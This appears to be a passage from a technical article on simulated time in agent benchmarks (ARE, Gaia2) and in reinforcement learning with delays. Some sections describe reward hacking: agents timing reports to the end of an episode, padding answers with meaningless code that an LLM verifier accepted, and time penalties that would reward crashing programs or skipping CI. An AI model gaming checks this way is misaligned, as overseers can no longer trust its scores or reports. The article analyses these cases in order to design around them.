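| Cost | Machines stay reserved all night | A sixtieth of the machine time | Mostly the model's tokens |
| Reproducibility | Poor | Poor | Good, if the charge for thinking is reproducible |

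A scaled clock shortens the wait for the reviewer, but its main problem, shown in the second row, is that it also makes the model appear sixty times slower. A designer can avoid this by stopping the clock during each model request and adding the thinking time separately.

When an environment uses a wall clock, the machine's speed can accidentally affect scores. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes an index of model performance, changed its grading sandboxes for the coding benchmark SciCode so that slow but correct code no longer counts as a failure.

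ARE's simulated clock follows real time while the agent works and jumps from event to event when the agent calls a wait tool. In VendingBench, a benchmark in which an agent runs a vending machine business, the clock moves only when the agent acts, and all new events arrive together each simulated morning. *ARE* therefore describes VendingBench as strictly synchronous.

An environment with a jumping clock can still run real software. When the agent opens a pull request, the environment can run the real tests immediately, save the result, and deliver it 25 simulated minutes later. The tests must run on a copy of the code as it was when the agent opened the request. The agent then gets a real test result after a realistic delay, and the developer waits only for the tests to run.

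### Charging the model for thinking

The simplest way to account for the time an agent spends thinking is to measure it. By default, ARE pauses the simulation during each request to the model, then moves the clock forward by the measured duration, leaving out time lost to repeated server errors. Meta got lower scores in internal experiments that ran in real time, largely because model providers limited the rate of requests.

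Measured time still depends on how busy the servers are, so the same response can be on time in one run and late in the next. ARE's environment is deterministic for a given starting state and random seed, but full runs can differ because a slower response can change the order of actions and events.

The alternative is to charge for tokens at a fixed rate:

$$\Delta = \frac{N_{\text{in}}}{v_{\text{in}}} + \frac{N_{\text{out}}}{v_{\text{out}}} + d$$

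$N_{\text{in}}$ is the number of uncached input tokens, $N_{\text{out}}$ is the number of generated tokens (including hidden reasoning), $v_{\text{in}}$ and $v_{\text{out}}$ are the speeds at which the model reads and writes tokens, and $d$ is a fixed network delay. The same outputs then take the same simulated time on any hardware. If all models are given the same speeds, the test favors models that need few tokens. Using each model's typical speeds instead comes closer to comparing the products people would use.

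A designer can also advance the clock by a fixed amount for each action. ARE's "instant" mode counts every action as one second, however long the model took. This is unrealistic but useful as a comparison, because it removes the effect of slow inference and leaves the rest of the test unchanged.

### The pull request in the queue

The table shows the pull request's timeline on a jumping clock. Thinking advances the clock by one second for every 80 tokens, and the table omits the formula's other terms. CI takes 25 minutes and the deployment takes five. The reviewer's reply arrives at a fixed time.

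| Clock | What happens | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00:00 | The user's request starts the agent | Another developer's merge, 16:20:00 |
| 16:00:10 | After 800 tokens, the agent opens the pull request | Merge, 16:20:00; CI result, 16:25:10 |
| 16:00:13 | After 240 tokens, the agent calls the wait tool | Unchanged |
| 16:20:00 | The merge changes the shared code; the policy sends no notification | CI result, 16:25:10 |
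| 16:25:10 | CI passes, and the notification ends the wait | Empty |
| 16:25:30 | After 1,600 tokens, the agent starts the deployment | New version live, 16:30:30 |
| 16:25:33 | After 240 tokens, the agent waits again | Unchanged |
| 16:30:30 | The new version goes live, and the notification ends the wait | Empty |
| 16:30:42 | After 960 tokens, the agent asks for a review | Reply, 09:12:00 |
| 16:30:45 | After 240 tokens, the agent waits again | Unchanged |
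| 09:12:00 | The reply arrives, and the agent continues | Empty |

The model generates 4,080 tokens in total, which takes 51 seconds, and the environment skips the rest of the 17 hours.

Suppose the user also writes "don't deploy yet" at 16:25:20, halfway through the agent's 20 seconds of thinking before the deployment. The message goes into the agent's inbox, but the agent reads it only at its next step, after the deployment has started at 16:25:30. In instant mode, the pull request would have opened at 16:00:01 and the deployment would have started at 16:25:02, before the user wrote. The designer therefore has to choose how much clock time thinking takes before deciding what a correct run looks like.

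### How Gaia2 checks a run

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark in the most detail. The benchmark's simulated phones have 12 apps with 101 tools, and each of the ten fictional owners has between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens of emails, chats and other content. Human annotators wrote 800 scenarios, 160 for each of five abilities: carrying out instructions, searching, noticing ambiguity, adapting to changes, and acting on time. Another 320 scenarios reuse some of these with random faults, or with other agents in place of the apps.

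In a typical Time scenario, the agent messages the colleagues its user is meeting that day to ask who will order the taxi, and orders one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. In others, it has to act every minute, or whenever a certain kind of email arrives. All are short enough to finish within five minutes, which made them easier to write and run.

For each scenario, the annotators drew a graph of the write actions that solve it, called oracle actions. The verifier compares these with the agent's own write actions and ignores reads, so the agent can look around as much as it likes. It works in four steps:

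1. It checks that the agent used each write tool exactly as often as the oracle did.
2. It goes through the oracle actions in an order that respects the graph, and looks for a matching agent action for each one. Items such as an email's ID must match exactly, while a language model compares free text.
3. It checks that the agent had already completed every action on which the matched one depends.
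4. If the oracle action has a delay of more than one second, it checks the time.

For the last step, let $t_a$ be the time of the agent's action, $t_p$ the time of the event or action it follows, and $\Delta t$ the intended delay in seconds. The action passes if

$$\Delta t - 5 \;\leq\; t_a - t_p \;\leq\; \Delta t + 25$$

If the agent sends its messages at 12:01:10, it has to order the taxi between 12:04:05 and 12:04:35. The time it spent finding the colleagues doesn't count against it, because the window is timed from when it sends the messages. Annotators gave "immediate" actions a delay of two seconds, so the agent has up to 27 seconds to take them.

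On 450 human-labelled runs, Gaia2's verifier agreed with the label 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. A language model given all the actions and criteria in one prompt was much too lenient, since only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct. The graph also makes Gaia2's verifier strict in that an agent fails if it sends the right message through the wrong messaging app, or if it puts an event in the wrong place and then corrects it.

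### Gaia2's results

Froger and colleagues ran every scenario three times with the same simple harness. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded for some of the models.

| Model | All scenarios | Execution | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 42.1 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking | 37.8 | 62.1 | 8.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 34.6 | 52.7 | 2.3 |
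| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8 | 39.2 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.2 | 31.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.4 | 8.3 | 5.8 |

GPT-5 with high reasoning led overall but did not complete any Time scenarios. The pattern is clearest across the three GPT-5 results, where more reasoning raised the score on ordinary instructions but lowered it on Time. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025) calls Time the hardest category for every model, but GPT-4o, a fast model that solved very little overall, did slightly worse on ambiguity.

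In instant mode, GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0% to 34.4% on Time, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. The only change was that time spent thinking no longer counted, so slow inference must have caused the failures that instant mode removed. The change also put GPT-5 ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet.

But GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the Time runs when every action took one second. Those failures must come from the model's judgement or from the harness. Gaia2's harness allows one tool call per step, which makes it hard or impossible to do several things at once, as some scenarios require. Froger and colleagues tested a version that allows parallel calls, and it changed the Time scores of four model configurations by less than two percentage points. They conclude that the models are the bottleneck, but they counted thinking time as usual in this test, so slow inference could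 have hidden the benefit of parallel calls. Running the parallel version in instant mode would settle whether the harness is limiting the scores.

Speed also affected scores outside the Time category. When Meta stopped GPT-5 with high reasoning after 30 minutes, its score fell by about 10 points on execution and 20 on search.

These scores are now out of date. The newest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* is from 30 September 2025, and GPT-5 is still at the top. Wizwand's *General AI Assistant tasks on GAIA 2*, which collects results from elsewhere and gives only overall scores, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly higher, at 43.7%, dated December 2025. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) evaluates agents on 128 of its scenarios and trains on 512 others. But none of these sources has a Time score for a 2026 model. The closest recent evidence is from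 the 100 small real-time games described earlier, where GPT-6 Astra did far worse without pauses. That suggests the gap persists, although those games require much faster reactions than ordering a taxi.

### Scoring early and late actions

Gaia2's 30-second timing window suits five-minute tasks. For longer tasks, the tolerance should depend on the consequences of acting early or late. If colleagues have three minutes to reply before the agent orders a taxi, ordering it after two is wrong. A deployment needed by 17:00 can't be too early, so it should have only an upper limit. The response to a failed CI run has no natural deadline, so a score that falls gradually with delay suits it better than pass or fail.

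All-or-nothing scoring is harsh on tasks with repeated actions. If an agent has to send a message every 30 seconds for five minutes and has a 95% chance of sending each one on time, it completes all ten only about 60% of the time. Reporting the share of actions done on time alongside the pass rate distinguishes this agent from one that never checked the time.

The window also rewards agents that allow for their own speed. Suppose a model needs 20 seconds per step. If it waits three minutes after messaging the colleagues and then orders the taxi, the order goes out at 12:04:30, five seconds before the limit. If it first checks for replies in a separate step, the order is 15 seconds late. It could check earlier, but then a reply might still arrive between the check and the order.

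Some tasks should reward the agent for doing nothing. Gaia2 penalises needless write actions, because the number of calls has to match the expected number. But its Time scenarios don't test whether an agent keeps watching when nothing happens, because each includes at least one action that is due at a particular time. SentinelBench's no-event tasks do test this. A designer can also write scenarios in pairs that are identical up to a certain moment, when an event occurs in only one of them. An agent that always acts, or always waits, gets half of the individual scenarios right, but it scores zero if only pairs with both versions correct are counted.

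### Agents that exploit the end of the simulation

If an episode always lasts an hour, an agent can learn to report the event in the last minute, when it has almost certainly happened. It can also learn to skip precautions that help only after the episode ends. If the simulation ends as soon as the agent deploys its change, a deployment that would crash the server ten minutes later gets full marks.

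Ending the episode at a random time makes the first strategy unreliable. If the episode has a 1% chance of ending in each simulated minute, the expected remaining time is always about 100 minutes, so the agent can't tell from the elapsed time how close the end is. Scoring the reaction time also makes late reports less attractive. For the second problem, the environment can continue for a few simulated hours after the agent's last action, carry out anything the agent scheduled, and then compute the score. With a jumping clock, this takes almost no real time.

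The designer also has to decide what happens when the agent ends its turn. ARE pauses the simulation until the next user message or environment event arrives. If a designer copies this rule without scheduling a next event, the simulation stops when an agent writes "I'll keep watching" and ends its turn, so the changes the agent is waiting for can't happen.

Agents can exploit the verifier too. When Meta used an early version as the reward in reinforcement learning, an agent learned to fill its answers with strings of meaningless code. The language model that compared the texts accepted them. Meta stopped this by adding a check on the style of the agent's messages.

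### What simulation leaves out

Simulated delays are realistic only if they are drawn from a realistic distribution. NVIDIA describes a hardware benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, that simulates tool calls with a median delay of one second. That may be typical of most calls, but a median doesn't show how long the rare slow ones are, and those took up most of the tool time in the recorded coding runs described earlier. Drawing delays at random from a log of real ones preserves these long waits. Replaying whole days from the log is better still, because it also preserves the periods when CI slows down for everyone because many developers are working.

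Failures of real services also come in clusters, because an outage tends to last a while. In Gaia2's noisy scenarios, a tool call fails with a probability of 10% by default. If these failures are independent, three attempts in a row all fail only once in a thousand times, so an agent learns to retry immediately. But if a service is unavailable for the same 10% of the time in outages that last 20 minutes on average, an agent that retries a minute after a failure will fail again about 95% of the time. The same outage may also take down the chat service that the agent would use to report the problem. A simulator can reproduce such outages by giving several tools a shared hidden state that switches between working and broken.

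People are the hardest part to simulate. In the talk that accompanied the paper, Froger and colleagues describe a scenario in which friends reply to an invitation after different delays and the agent must wait for all of them. But five minutes is too short to simulate someone going home for the night or on holiday. If everyone in the simulation eventually replies, the best policy is to keep waiting, and an agent trained or tuned there has no reason to send a reminder.

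To make silence informative, some simulated people must never answer. Let $q$ be the share who never do, and $S(t)$ the share of the others who still haven't answered after time $t$. If a person has been silent for that long, the probability that no answer will come is

$$P(\text{never} \mid \text{silent until } t) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,S(t)}$$

If 5% of people never answer, and 5% of the others take longer than three days, then someone who has been silent for three days has about a 51% chance of never answering. An agent in such a simulation can learn to ask someone else at that point. The simulated people should also sometimes answer only half the question or change their minds, and a reminder should make a reply more likely.

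Generated content can also contradict the clock. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that the timestamps of Gaia2's messages may not fit the owner's calendar. ARE can produce many variations of a single task from a template, but Meta warns that agents may do well on these and still struggle with natural requests.

### Checking an asynchronous environment

The label "asynchronous" covers very different designs. These checks show how an environment really treats time:

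1. **Run an agent that only waits.** Events should still happen and change the state. If new events appear only after the agent acts, the environment is synchronous.
2. Add 60 seconds to the charge for each response. Some deadlines should now fail. If every score stays the same, either thinking costs nothing or the tasks don't depend on it.
3. Schedule an event in the middle of a model request. Check in the log that it changed the state before the agent's next action, and that the agent received the notification afterwards.
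4. Replay the same recorded outputs twice with the same seed, and compare the event logs. Any difference means that measured latency or some other outside influence is affecting the result.
5. Have the agent run `date` and `sleep 60`. Both should follow the simulated clock. Meta notes that for agents that write code, Python's own clock has to match the simulation.
6. Score some trivial agents, such as one that never acts, one that acts immediately and one that reports just before the end. If any of them does well, the scores for real agents mean little.
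7. Look up where the delays come from, how long the longest ones are, whether failures occur together, and whether some people never reply.
8. Run the benchmark both with normal charges for thinking and with a fixed charge of one second, and publish both scores. Include the model's speed, the treatment of server errors, and whether a timeout counts as a failure.

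## Training an agent on delays and moving worlds

A test may run each episode a few times, but training needs many thousands of attempts, so a wait that only slows down a test can make training impractical. How training handles waits also affects what the agent learns about them.

### The cost of a 40-minute wait

Suppose each training step uses 256 rollouts with five minutes of work each, and the trainer updates the model when all of them have finished. If one rollout waits 40 minutes for CI, the step takes 45 minutes and the processors are idle for most of that time. Even rare waits affect nearly every step. If 1% of rollouts include one, the share of steps with at least one wait is

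$$1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 0.92$$

The table shows how long a run of 640 steps, the number Schneider and colleagues used, would take with room for 256 rollouts at a time. Without waits, it would take 2.2 days.

| Training method | 1% of rollouts wait 40 minutes | 1% wait overnight, 16 hours 17 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer waits for every rollout | 19 days | 403 days |
| Asynchronous RL | 2.4 days | 6.6 days |
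| Simulated clock that jumps | 2.2 days | 2.2 days |

The last row assumes that the environment has a saved CI result and doesn't need to run the real tests.

Asynchronous RL saves so much time because the other rollouts and the model updates continue while one rollout waits. It doesn't make the environment asynchronous.

Waiting still ties up machines. *MintAct* (Gao, Tian et al., 2026) describes asynchronous RL for Apple's models that operate phones, desktops and websites. Each virtual desktop gets ten processor cores and 40 GB of memory and stays reserved for one rollout until that rollout ends, so an overnight wait would tie up those resources all night.

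Long rollouts also go out of date. In the example, the trainer would update the model about 66 times during the overnight wait, so the actions before the wait would come from a much older version. Gao and colleagues limit how much these outdated samples can change the model. A simulated clock avoids both problems because the rollout finishes within minutes.

### When fast rollouts dominate

Asynchronous RL can also teach a model to prefer quick actions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a small model to write programs for Kaggle's machine-learning competitions. On a text classification task, the model ended up using a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs scored higher.

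The paper gives two reasons. Slow programs often hit the time limit, and fewer of them finish in a given period. If the model chooses action $x$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi(x \mid s)$, and the action takes $\Delta t_x$, the number of samples collected in time $T$ is roughly

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x \mid s)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

To compensate, Yang and colleagues multiply each update by the action's duration, divided by the average duration in the batch. With this change, the model found a slower program that scored higher. Its programs still became faster on average as training went on.

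The formula fits workers that each repeat one kind of program, but not a worker that chooses a new program whenever it finishes one. If such a worker chooses one-minute and ten-minute programs equally often, it completes about ten of each in 110 minutes. Fast programs then dominate only if the trainer uses whichever results arrive first or discards late ones. If it does neither, weighting by duration would favour slow programs. Before adding weights, developers should check whether slow rollouts make up a smaller share of the samples that reach the trainer than of the rollouts that started.

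Gao and colleagues had a similar problem with groups of tasks, because some types of device took about ten times as long per rollout as others. They filled each update with 32 tasks from mobile devices and 32 from desktops, and paused the faster type when it got a full batch ahead. If one type couldn't supply enough useful tasks, the system filled the batch from the other after a limited wait. Similar quotas would also work for a mix of tasks with and without long waits.

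### What a timeout teaches

Training also needs a rule for rollouts that reach a time limit. Suppose the agent attempts the bug fix eight times. Four attempts succeed, two are wrong, and two reach the limit while CI is still running. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Many training methods, including the one in *MintAct*, subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If the difference is positive, the agent's choices in that attempt become more likely, and if it is negative, they become less likely.

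| Treatment of the two timeouts | Successful attempts | Wrong attempts | Timed-out attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as failures | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Mask them, so that they don't count | +0.33 | −0.67 | No effect |
| Use an estimated final reward of 0.8 | +0.30 | −0.70 | +0.10 |

Scoring a timeout as a failure teaches the agent to avoid whatever took so long. That is right if the agent started a command that never ends, but wrong if it was sensibly waiting for CI.

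Gao and colleagues mask rollouts affected by system failures, invalid states or execution timeouts, since a low score would not reflect what the agent did. This avoids penalizing the agent for a slow machine. But if the mask also covers timeouts that the agent caused, training does nothing to discourage them. The mask also removes slow attempts that would have succeeded with more time. A developer could use the logs to identify timeouts caused by the machine and mask only those.

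Their rollouts also end after a maximum number of turns, and each action counts as one turn however long it takes. In their tests, the limit was 30 turns for operating a device, so an agent that checked a 40-minute CI run every minute would run out of turns before the result arrived, while an agent that waited in one call would not.

The theory behind the table's last row comes from *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017), which distinguishes time limits that are part of the task from those that exist only to make training convenient.

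If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap for a reward of 1. Each further step in the trap gives a reward of -1, so the best plan is to jump at the very last step. An agent that can't tell how much time is left can't learn this plan. Similarly, an agent with a deployment due at 17:00 can learn when a shortcut is worth the risk only if its training prompts include the remaining time.

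If the limit exists only for convenience, training should estimate the reward that the agent would still have earned. Let $r$ be the latest reward, $s'$ the state the agent has reached, $\hat{v}(s')$ the estimated value of continuing from there, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The training target is then

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task has really ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

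Pardo and colleagues tested both cases on a simulated hopping robot. A robot given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but would have made it fall if the run had continued. A robot trained with the estimated value, in episodes of only 200 steps, could then hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

This solution needs an estimate of future reward, which methods that only compare complete attempts, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), don't provide. Schneider and colleagues use GRPO, as does *MintAct*. With a simulated clock, the developer can often avoid the problem by letting the episode continue until CI finishes.

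### Discounting by elapsed time

Standard reinforcement learning discounts rewards by the number of steps, so an hour's wait counts the same as listing a directory. A semi-Markov decision process adds a duration to each action. The value of an episode can then depend on when each reward arrives:

$$G = \sum_k \gamma^{t_k} r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward after step $k$, and $t_k$ is the time that has passed by then.

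Suppose an agent can repair a failed build in two ways. It can push a likely fix and wait for CI, or it can reproduce the failure on its own machine first. Both repairs work and earn a reward of 1. The durations in this example are invented.

| Method | Steps | Time | Value at 1% discount per step | Value at 1% discount per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push and wait for CI | 3 | 41 minutes | 0.97 | 0.66 |
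| Reproduce the failure locally | 10 | 5 minutes | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Discounting per step favours a method that uses fewer steps, even if it takes eight times as long. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) shows that this preference for long actions arises whenever the only reward comes at the end of an episode. The paper treats the preference as an advantage because long actions help its agent explore. In a coding agent, the same preference would favour one very long sleep over several short checks.

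The discount rate has to suit the task. At 1% per minute, a reward that arrives after the overnight review is worth only 0.00005 of its undiscounted value, so the agent would learn that asking for a review is pointless. At 1% per hour, it is worth 0.85. Without a discount, the agent has no reason to prefer the faster method.

### Charging for time

Instead of discounting, a developer can subtract a charge for the time that each action takes. The difficulty is choosing the price. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, base it on how much reward the agent could earn in the same time. For an action with reward $r$ and duration $\delta$, the adjusted reward is

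$$\tilde{r} = r - \hat{\rho}\,\delta$$

where $\hat{\rho}$ is an estimate of the best achievable reward per unit of time.

To see how to work out the penalty for time, suppose program A scores 0.80 in ten minutes and program B scores 0.75 in two.

1. At a price of zero, A is better. It earns 0.08 per minute, which becomes the new price.
2. At that price, A is worth 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 and B is worth 0.75 − 0.16 = 0.59, so B is better. B earns 0.375 per minute, which becomes the next price.
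3. At 0.375 per minute, B is worth 0 and A is worth −2.95. B is still better, so the price stays the same.

In practice, an agent can write too many programs to compare them all, so Tian and Yang estimate the price from a record of past attempts and update it during training.

A Qwen3.5-4B model trained on 22 machine-learning tasks with a penalty for time did 19.2% better on average than a copy trained only on scores, given the same total running time. This average leaves out the tasks with the largest and smallest improvement. In one task, the time-penalised model's program ran in 5 seconds with an error of 0.469, while the other model's program took 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727. Comparing the models at equal running time suits a method that optimises reward per unit of time.

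Penalizing time can also reward failure. With a penalty of 0.375 per minute, a working program that scores 0.70 in two and a half minutes gets a reward of −0.24, while one that crashes after a second gets −0.006. A model would learn to write programs that fail on the first line. Tian and Yang prevent this by counting every failure as having used the full time limit and giving it a reward of −10. Working programs then get a higher reward than broken ones, but a program that needed one more minute gets the same penalty as one that crashed immediately.

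A similar problem would affect the pull request. Suppose an agent that waits 25 minutes for CI always delivers a correct change, while an agent that merges without CI is right 70% of the time. A correct change earns a reward of 1, and each minute of delay subtracts 0.02. The average reward is then 0.50 for waiting and 0.70 for skipping CI. Any penalty above 0.012 per minute would train the agent to skip CI.

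The environment should count a merge without CI as a failure. The penalty for delay should cover only the delay that the agent can avoid, such as the time between the CI result and the agent's response. That penalty alone would encourage constant polling, so each request to the model needs a penalty too. Penalizing the whole wait makes sense only if the agent could have used that time for something else, as in Tian and Yang's repeated attempts at a task.

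### Reinforcement learning in moving games

The work of Schneider and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its real-time loop, shows how much training can help when the world moves while the agent thinks. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in two small games, Frogger and Snake. The training had three parts:

- **Real-time rollouts.** The model trains in the real-time loop, with time measured in tokens.
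- **Observations during reasoning.** The harness adds each new game state to the model's context while it is still thinking. Without this, the model sees the new state only after it has acted.
- **Gradual time pressure.** Training starts with 1,600 tokens between updates of the game and shortens this interval every 40 steps. If the target is 50 tokens, the interval shrinks by about a fifth each time.

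Each game had three training tasks and one held-out task. In Frogger, for example, the model learned to cross the road in training, and the held-out task was to cross and then return to the start.

The researchers compared this model with others that also started from Qwen3-4B. One was trained on a synchronous version of the games. Another used budget forcing, which cuts off the model's reasoning when the interval ends and makes it choose a move. The table shows the percentage of games each model won in the held-out Frogger task.

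| Training | 400 tokens | 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 49.2 | 8.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Budget forcing | 97.2 | 27.8 | 27.3 | 24.2 |
| All three parts | 94.6 | 91.8 | 88.3 | 69.3 |

The synchronous model lost only when a car hit the frog before the model had chosen a move. With budget forcing, the model always moved in time, but with a budget of 50 tokens it made a fatal mistake in 76% of games. The model with all three parts lost 19% of games by acting too late and 12% by choosing a bad move.

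Across both games, the synchronous model lost at least 97% of its reward at the highest speed. The model with all three parts lost 18% on the training tasks and 31% on the held-out ones. Even at 50 tokens, it did at least as well as a model trained to answer without reasoning, so brief reasoning was still useful under extreme time pressure.

AgileThinker, which runs planning and reactive threads in parallel, also did poorly in this comparison, averaging 18% of the possible reward on the held-out tasks. But here it used the synchronously trained 4-billion-parameter model, whereas its original tests used much larger ones, so the result doesn't show that training would beat AgileThinker with a stronger model.

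Schneider and colleagues added the parts one at a time in Snake to see what each contributed. The table gives the share of the possible reward earned.

| Training | Training tasks, 200 / 100 / 50 tokens | Held-out task, 200 / 100 / 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 0.16 / 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.17 / 0.02 / 0.01 |
| With real-time rollouts | 0.56 / 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.56 / 0.52 |
| With observations during reasoning | 0.94 / 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.56 / 0.57 |
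| With gradual time pressure | 0.94 / 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.73 / 0.60 |

Real-time rollouts added the most, 48 percentage points on average. Observations during reasoning added 10, mostly at the slowest speed, and gradual time pressure added another 17. Adding the parts in another order might have changed these contributions. For instance, observations during reasoning might have helped more at high speed if the model had already trained with gradual time pressure.

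The evidence comes from one small model and two simple games with a few possible moves. A separate model also seems to have been trained for each speed, so it isn't clear whether one model could adjust to a speed it didn't know in advance. The schedule requires control over how fast the world moves, which a developer has in a simulator but not in the physical world. As noted earlier, the token clock also leaves out waiting.

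### Turning tool delays into tokens

A token clock can measure waiting time if it also advances while the model pauses. Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) used such a clock in *Speculative Interaction Agents* to train voice assistants that start working before the user finishes speaking.

The simulator converts every delay into tokens at an assumed speed of 100 to 200 tokens per second. At 150 tokens per second, a tool that takes 0.8 seconds returns its result after 120 tokens. The model can keep reasoning or call other tools until then. When the result or the user's next words arrive, the simulator interrupts the model and adds the new text. If the model has nothing to do, it writes a pause marker and the clock jumps to the next event.

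The assistant may run tools that only read information as soon as it has enough of the request. The harness holds back any tool call that changes something, such as sending a message, until the user has finished the request. The model can correct or cancel these calls in the meantime.

Hooper and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, instead of reinforcement learning. To create the examples, they split written requests into short pieces and used synthetic speech to determine when each piece would arrive. A larger model identified the earliest moment each correct tool call was possible and wrote the reasoning behind it. In 10% of the examples, the assistant makes a wrong call early and corrects it later. Training also ignores the last token before each interruption, so the model doesn't learn to stop there.

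The experiments tested two small models on HotpotQA, which requires several searches to answer a question, and TinyAgent, a set of tasks for a personal assistant on a laptop. They also tested an OpenAI model for live conversation, which received examples in its prompt but no extra training. The table gives the accuracy in per cent and the response time for the ordinary and asynchronous methods.

| Model and test | Ordinary method | Asynchronous method |
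|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA | 68.6%, 2.7 s | 67.5%, 1.2 s |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TinyAgent | 65.6%, 4.1 s | 62.1%, 2.5 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HotpotQA | 70.4%, 2.3 s | 68.7%, 1.1 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TinyAgent | 66.8%, 5.0 s | 65.2%, 2.5 s |
| OpenAI model, HotpotQA | 71.6%, 4.5 s | 71.0%, 3.6 s |
| OpenAI model, TinyAgent | 54.9%, 7.6 s | 53.2%, 4.4 s |

All three models answered faster and lost between 0.6 and 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. But the small models' speed gains disappeared when people spoke naturally. Hooper and colleagues collected 177 spoken requests with hesitations, repetitions and changes of mind. On these, Qwen's accuracy fell from 22.0% with the ordinary method to 13.6% with the asynchronous one, and its response time, measured on ten samples, rose from 9.3 to 14.3 seconds. Llama also became slower and less accurate. The models sometimes kept repeating the same action,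 apparently because real speech differed too much from the tidy requests in training.

### Training or a better harness

Hooper and colleagues also ran small models with ordinary fine-tuning in the asynchronous harness. Qwen scored 33.4% on HotpotQA and 14.3% on TinyAgent, compared with 67.5% and 62.1% after training on simulated delays. The harness was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the training.

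The OpenAI model in Hooper and colleagues' test needed no extra training. This agrees with the earlier AsyncFC results, where large models used placeholders for pending results with little or no loss of accuracy. However, OpenAI built its model for live conversation, so it may already have had similar training. The case for extra training is therefore strongest for small models. TicToc's preference training, which improved decisions about when to repeat a tool call, also used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

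A harness change also works with the next model, whereas training has to be repeated for each one. The harness can enforce a rule exactly, such as holding back a message until the user has finished, and can supply missing facts, such as the current time. Training may also teach habits that fit only the simulator, as the results with natural speech suggest.

Training is more useful where the agent has to use judgement. A harness can cut off reasoning after 50 tokens, but in Frogger this mostly replaced late moves with bad ones. The model did better if it had learned for itself when to stop thinking.

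Improving the harness first makes sense for most developers. If the agent has timestamps, notifications and a way to wait, but still gives up early or acts on old information, those failures are worth training on. The training environment should use the same harness and waiting tools as the finished product. Otherwise the model may learn to work around limits that the product doesn't have.

The delays in these experiments were short. Hooper and colleagues' simulated laptop tools took between half a second and a second. At their token speeds, the longest interval in Schneider and colleagues' training would last 8 to 16 seconds. The results therefore provide little evidence about how an agent would learn to handle a review that takes all night.

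A simulator can skip overnight waits, so training doesn't have to run in real time. It is harder to create episodes in which the wait matters, for example because the shared code changes overnight or the reviewer never replies. A developer could train an agent on waits from seconds to days, leaving out those between two and six hours, and then test it on the omitted waits. If it fails on these but succeeds on shorter and longer ones, it has probably memorised the simulator's delays instead of learning to use the clock.
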